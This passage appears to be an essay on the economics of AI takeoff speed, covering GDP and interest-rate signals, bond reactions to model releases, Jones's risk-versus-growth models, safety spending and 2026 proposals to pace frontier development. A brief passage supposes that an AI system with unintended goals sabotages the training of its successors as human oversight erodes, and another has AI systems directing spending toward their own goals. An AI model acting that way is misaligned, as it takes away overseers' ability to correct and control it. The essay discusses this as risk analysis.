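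Suppose world output starts its first one-year doubling in late 2028. Christiano's test counts the takeoff as slow only if output has already doubled over a four-year period. Output has grown by roughly 3 percent a year for the past two years, so it would have to grow by about 37 percent in each of the next two to meet that condition. Anyone who expects AI to transform production that early should therefore expect a fast takeoff by this test, with little warning from GDP.

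Separate figures for the AI sector would give more warning than the total for the whole economy, because growth in one part can hide decline in another. Furman finds that US private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP since 2023–24. The total could even mislead people about AI's progress. If the building boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, the same model implies that US growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year. Many people would conclude that AI had failed, even if laboratories were still improving their software on existing chips.

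### What interest rates should reveal

Investors do not have to wait for growth to rise. If they expect a takeoff in ten years, they can buy or sell long-term bonds today. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting inflation, are the best place to look for such expectations. Their starting point is a standard equation:

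r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth rate of consumption. ρ measures how much people prefer having things now rather than later, partly because they might die first. σ measures how willing people are to consume more in some years and less in others. It is unrelated to the elasticity of substitution between inputs.

Hanson's estimate of the return investors require is the case in which σ is 1 and ρ is 3 percent. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1 percent, expected growth of 1 percent a year implies a real interest rate of 2 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent implies a rate of 31 percent. If σ is 2 instead, expected growth of 30 percent implies a rate of 16 percent, which is still far above real rates in rich countries in recent decades.

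Real interest rates should also rise if investors expect AI to cause extinction rather than make them rich, because expected extinction raises ρ. If everyone thought there was an even chance that humanity would be dead in a year, someone lending $10 for a year would have to be promised $20 back to break even on average.

In an earlier version of the argument, posted online in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish calculated what real interest rates would be if investors believed well-known forecasts of AI progress. They assumed a 2 percent chance of transformative AI each year until 2030, rising to 4 percent later. They also assumed that its arrival would have an 85 percent chance of bringing 30 percent annual growth and a 15 percent chance of causing extinction. Under these assumptions, the model's 30-year real rate was 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent if transformative AI was impossible.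 An even chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points. The actual US rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, and it has not risen by anything close to 13 points since.

Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were giving very little weight to transformative AI within ten years. If investors were wrong, anyone who recognized the mistake could make a fortune. A rise of 3 percentage points in long-term real rates would cut the value of US government bonds by roughly $1 trillion, and people who had bet against those bonds would collect much of that sum.

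Evidence from past economies supports the link between growth and interest rates, but not very strongly. In data on inflation-linked bonds from several countries, Chow and colleagues find that real rates are about 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point of growth that forecasters expect. Expected growth explains only about a quarter of the variation in those rates, and about 1 percent of the variation in real rates in a larger set of ordinary bonds. If the same relationship held for changes much larger than any yet observed, expected growth of 30 percent would raise real rates by about 17 points.

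Share prices are harder to interpret. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that investors expect large profits from AI. But a few firms can make large profits without fast growth for everyone, and faster growth can even lower share prices by raising interest rates. If a share will pay $1 next year and its payments grow as fast as the economy, its price is 1/(r − g). With σ at 0.5 and ρ at 1 percent, an increase in expected growth from 2 to 5 percent would raise r from 5 to 11 percent and cut the price from $33 to $17. With σ above 1, the price would rise instead.

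### How bond prices react to new models

A more direct test is how interest rates respond when investors learn something about AI. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at US government bonds around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading laboratories released major models. Yields, the returns investors earn on bonds, fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least three weeks. They should have risen if investors had taken each release as a sign that a takeoff was closer.

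The simplest version of Andrews and Farboodi's model allows two explanations for this. Either each release lowered investors' expectations of growth, or it lowered the yearly chance they gave to "doom" (extinction) or "bliss" (growth so fast that nothing is scarce) by about 0.13 percentage points. Economists cannot use bond prices to tell doom from bliss, because an investor has no use for a bond payment in either case.

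Fifteen falls of 0.13 percentage points add up to about 2 points. Unless other news kept raising their estimates, investors would have had to believe at the start of 2023 that the chance of doom or bliss was at least 2 percent a year. That belief is hard to reconcile with the low real interest rates of 2022, so lower expected growth, or something outside the model, seems a better explanation.

The newer version of the study, Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), examined 30 releases up to December 2025 and again found that long-term yields fell. The falls were concentrated around releases that forecasters took as good news about the pace of AI progress. This makes the result more puzzling, because Chow and colleagues argue that such news should push yields up, whether investors expect wealth or extinction.

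*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* disputes the usual interpretation, that investors became more pessimistic about growth. Greater uncertainty could in theory lower yields even if expected growth rose, because people save more when they are unsure how rich they will be. Chow and colleagues give an equation for this case:

r = ρ + g/σ − V/(2σ²)

V is the variance of growth, the square of its standard deviation. Suppose σ is 1, ρ is 1 percent, and investors are at first certain of 2 percent growth, so the real rate is 3 percent. If they then expect 5 percent growth with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the rate falls to 1.5 percent. However, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that changes in uncertainty about growth did not seem to explain the falls in yields. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs also have a reason to save more, although asset prices depend more on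 what wealthy investors do.

These studies are better evidence that investors pay attention to AI than of what they expect from it. The level of interest rates is also hard to interpret during an investment boom. Companies that borrow to build data centres push rates up even if nobody expects a takeoff, and so does a central bank trying to keep inflation down.

### Why markets could miss a catastrophe

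Markets sometimes reveal information that is not public. After the United States announced its hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen by 461 percent, while shares in producers of other possible ingredients had not moved. He correctly concluded that the bombs contained lithium, a fact that was still secret. But those traders could expect to profit soon, in a world that would go on much as before.

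Someone who foresees an AI catastrophe may be unable to profit from it. A bet against a long-term bond fund can gain about 60 percent if real interest rates rise by 3 percentage points, but only if other investors change their minds before the catastrophe. In a sudden takeoff, rates may never rise, and the person who was right will have paid for the bet for years without any return. In a takeoff lasting several years, investors would have time to notice and the bet might pay off, so markets have this weakness mainly when takeoff is fast.

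Chow and colleagues reply that people who expect a catastrophe can also borrow money and spend it now, which benefits them even if market prices never reflect the risk. But banks will not lend most people large sums for 30 years without collateral. Some investors can borrow that much, but if only a few of them expect a catastrophe, they cannot easily move a market worth about $17 trillion.

Most investors may also be wrong. They have no experience of a takeoff, and many probably rely on economists, who mostly expect fairly ordinary growth even from very capable AI. Markets are useful for combining knowledge spread across many people, but they are much less useful when nearly all of those people make the same mistake.

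It is also unclear whether investors who expect money to lose its use should save or spend. If AI makes everything abundant, or if whoever controls it ignores property rights, savings will be worthless and people should spend them now, which would raise interest rates. But if property rights survive and machines do all the work, people who own nothing may never have another chance to acquire property, so they should save as much as they can, which would lower rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects more generally that economic growth can take different forms. Ten times as much of today's food and clothing would make an extra dollar nearly worthless to most people, but a treatment that added fifty healthy years to their lives could make them want to save every dollar until they could buy it.

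## What a possible fast takeoff changes in assessing AI risk

Governments that cannot count on a warning have to decide how much to prepare for a fast takeoff that may never happen. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the takeoff will be fast, and that a fast one would do 50 times as much harm as a gradual one. If the harm from a gradual takeoff counts as 1, the expected loss is

0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9

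The fast case accounts for 5 of the 5.9 in expected loss, or about 85 percent. An economist who predicted a gradual takeoff would probably be right, but a risk assessment that considered only that path would miss most of the expected loss.

Both inputs are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. The table shows the fast case's share of the expected loss for other values.

| Chance of a fast takeoff | If it does 5 times as much harm | If it does 50 times as much harm |
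|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5 percent | 34 percent |
| 10 percent | 36 percent | 85 percent |
| 30 percent | 68 percent | 96 percent |

Critics also object that this kind of arithmetic can justify anything, because anyone can invent a one-in-a-million threat that is ten million times as bad and so outweighs everything else. Harm has an upper limit, though, if we count only people alive now and nothing is worse than everyone dying. If a gradual takeoff did 1 percent as much harm as everyone dying, a fast one could be at most 100 times as bad, and a one-in-a-million chance of it would hardly matter. But the evidence on takeoff speed does not make a takeoff of a few months anywhere near that unlikely.

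How much effort to spend on a scenario depends on how much of its harm can be prevented, as well as on its share of the expected loss. In the example, a program that prevented 2 percent of the harm in the fast case would reduce the expected loss by 0.1, while one that prevented 20 percent of the harm in the gradual case would reduce it by 0.18.

Slowing AI down to reduce the risk also has a downside. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, every year of delay will lead to deaths that earlier treatments would have prevented.

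### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs such gains against existential risk, which in this model means the chance that AI kills everyone. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g

Here g is the growth AI brings in a year, δ is the chance of extinction from using it for that year, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and standard estimates value a year of life at about $250,000, so v is about 6. If AI brings 10 percent growth at a 1 percent risk, the risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the growth, so people should use it. At a 2 percent risk, the equivalent loss is 12 percent, which is more than the growth, so they should stop at once.

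As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. How quickly v rises depends on a number γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. In that case, with a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, people should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction.

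In a second version of the model, people face all of the risk at the moment they adopt AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption immediately | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent |

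When γ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption is only a little better than fast growth. So unless γ is close to 1, the speed of growth hardly changes how much risk is worth taking. A fast takeoff would matter mainly by changing the size of the risk. Longer lives have a much bigger effect on how much risk is worth taking, because people would be risking years of life to gain years of life.

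Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, but we can use the same equations to evaluate it. When γ is 2 and AI brings 10 percent growth and halves the death rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. If AI brings the same growth without lowering the death rate, the threshold is about 0.2 points. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension* adds a choice to pause to the model and finds that pausing is best in some cases.

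The model contains no wages, prices or courts, so it could still apply if a takeoff eliminated them. Its other assumptions are more questionable. It assumes people can stop after four and a half years, but they might not get that chance in a fast takeoff. It also assumes everyone gets an equal share of the gains. If a few owners kept them all, everyone else would be taking the risk for nothing. Finally, it treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, which many people would reject.

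### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP when they faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per capita.

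In the model, spending lowers the risk to

δ₀ × (1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^X)

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and X is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The first year's worth removes a fraction ξ of the removable part. Jones's central case has a 1 percent risk that arrives in ten years, with φ and ξ both at one half. The paper concludes that people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year until then, even if they care nothing about future generations. Across 10 million combinations of assumptions, the average is 8.1 percent. The best amount is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the combinations and zero in 33 percent.

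These figures, from a March 2025 draft, are too high because the draft counts ten years of lost consumption as if they were one. In the central case, each American would pay about $134,000 over the ten years to lower the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. Counting all ten years, the best amount to spend against a 1 percent risk is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. The draft's answer of 15.8 percent would be correct for a risk of 10 percent.

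The case for large spending therefore depends on a higher risk than Jones assumed, though many experts' estimates are at least that high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The table shows the corrected result for a 5 percent risk.

| Time until the danger arrives | Best spending per year |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.5 percent of GDP |
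| 10 years | 8.3 percent |
| 5 years | 17 percent |
| 1 year | 35 percent |

A faster takeoff calls for more spending each year if money spent in a rush reduces risk just as effectively. It probably doesn't, because safety researchers need time to run experiments and learn from them. If a year's GDP spent in a rush removed only a fifth of the removable risk instead of half, the best amount to spend in the last year would be zero. The possibility of a fast takeoff is therefore a reason to spend early, before anyone knows how fast it will be.

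Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They consider such analysis a better guide for democratic governments than arguments about distant generations, which imply that people today should accept extreme sacrifices.

### How a fast takeoff could add to the danger

Jones takes the size of the risk as an input. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes three ways a fast takeoff could increase the risk.

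AI capabilities could advance faster than society can respond. Governments would have less time to agree not to build a dangerous technology, and AI that can help design a virus might arrive before developers know how to prevent its misuse. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the Americans would have chosen a different and much riskier course. Most of this danger would disappear if the same technologies arrived over fifty years.

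People could also lose oversight of AI research. As they do less of it themselves, they have fewer chances to notice problems and lose the expertise to fix them. An AI system with unintended goals might then sabotage the training of its successors. Gradual automation could erode expertise too, but Ord points out that speed makes the problem worse. If each new model is far more capable than the last, society cannot learn from the harm that moderately capable models do.

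The remaining danger is to checks on power. Courts, rival companies and foreign governments cannot restrain a person or group that can vastly outthink them. A country might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one within months, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this. A leader with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade or manipulate key officials.

None of this is certain. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it surpasses people at most other things, which would give society time to react. AI could also speed up safety research. But even an accurate forecast of growth or wages would leave out all three dangers.

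Economic theory helps explain why companies might accept too much of this risk. A laboratory that speeds up its research keeps most of the profit but shares the danger with everyone else. Economists call such harm to others an *externality* and usually recommend taxing or regulating it. Jones suggests studying a tax on AI chips that would fund safety research.

### Losing influence without a sudden jump

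*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a slow takeoff could end in catastrophe, and much of its argument is economic. Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because businesses need their work. Governments educate their citizens and give them a say partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could do all these jobs better, businesses and governments would have less reason to serve people.

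Competition would drive the change, even if no AI system sought power and nobody planned a takeover. A firm that had people check every decision would lose customers to one that let AI decide. Young people would stop training for work they expected AI to take over, and the resulting skills shortage would speed up automation.

People might not notice for a long time that they direct a shrinking share of spending, because they could be getting richer. Suppose AI systems direct 1 percent of all spending towards goals of their own, and this spending grows by 30 percent a year while people's spending grows by 3 percent. After 20 years, people are 80 percent richer but direct about half of all spending. After 30 years, they direct about 8 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this declining share relative disempowerment. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI systems outbid people for land and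 energy until people can no longer afford necessities.

Voters could try to stop this with taxes or laws. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios, which it says assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment might well cause enough unrest to interrupt that progress. People can also keep political influence after they stop working, as pensioners do, although pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work. The economic claim that competition rewards firms for replacing people is stronger than the political claim that people could not respond.

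This risk comes from AI's capability, so it would remain even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to spread. In the opening example, if ordinary competition made a gradual takeoff five times as harmful as we had thought, the expected loss would rise from 5.9 to 9.5, and the fast takeoff's share of that loss would fall from 85 to 53 percent. Economic reasoning can therefore raise an estimate of AI risk as well as lower it.

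### What to prepare before anyone knows the speed

Some measures would help whether takeoff is fast or slow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends that governments consider placing independent auditors inside laboratories and require companies to report how much of their research AI does. It also recommends improving medical defences against engineered diseases and giving citizens access to AI that can detect unlawful uses of AI by those in power. Such access would be just as useful against a gradual loss of influence.

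Other measures would matter mostly in a fast takeoff, but governments would have to prepare them beforehand. A treaty limiting automated research would do little unless each side could check what runs in the other's data centres, and inventing ways to do that takes years. The paper also suggests emergency plans, war games and procedures for pausing particular AI research at a data centre. If the takeoff turned out to be slow, governments could leave these tools unused, and little would be lost.

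Forethought adds that agreements to share power after a takeoff are feasible only if people make them before it begins. A company or country that doesn't know whether it will win has a reason to promise the losers a share, but loses that reason once it has won. Forethought also proposes spreading data centres and chip production across several democratic countries.

Powers to slow AI down could themselves be dangerous, because a government might use them to hold back every company except a favourite. That would weaken the checks on power that the policy was meant to protect.

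### Proposals to limit the pace

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, distinguishes this from a pause. He compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least not without a way to turn the engine off.

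In September, Amodei called for a slowdown so that work on preventing harm could keep up with AI's capabilities. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside laboratories, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Amodei rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

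*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the 14-day wait could lengthen over time.

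A compulsory wait would set a minimum time for each round of self-improvement. If each round doubled software efficiency and the wait were the only delay, a 14-day wait would allow 26 rounds a year and a 67-million-fold gain. A 90-day wait would allow four rounds and a 16-fold gain. Training a frontier model can already take about three months, so for now a 14-day wait would make a round only about 15 percent longer, while a 90-day wait would double its length. But companies could still use their older models for research during the wait, and the rule would not limit how much they gained per round.

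Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly inadequate. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. He supposes six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would then total 84 days, and six waits of 90 days about a year and a half.

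Judging by Jones's equations, the longer waits would be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction by about one percentage point, even if they delayed all of AI's benefits by the full year and a half. The 84-day delay would need to lower it by only about 0.15 points. That is a good argument for longer waits than Anthropic's, if people use the time to make AI safer. Whether companies should stop altogether depends on how much risk further safety work could remove.

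A company that waits alone also gives up part of its lead. Rivals are only a few months behind, so a company that waited 90 days for every model could soon fall behind a competitor that didn't, and the takeoff would happen there instead. This is why Amodei wants a law, but Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that people outside Anthropic have responded coolly to his proposals. Some critics have accused the company of trying to shape regulation to its own advantage.

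A limit on AI progress would be harder to enforce than a waiting period, because there is no agreed way to measure progress. Regulators can count the days in a waiting period, but they would still have to decide which models are advanced enough for the rule to apply.
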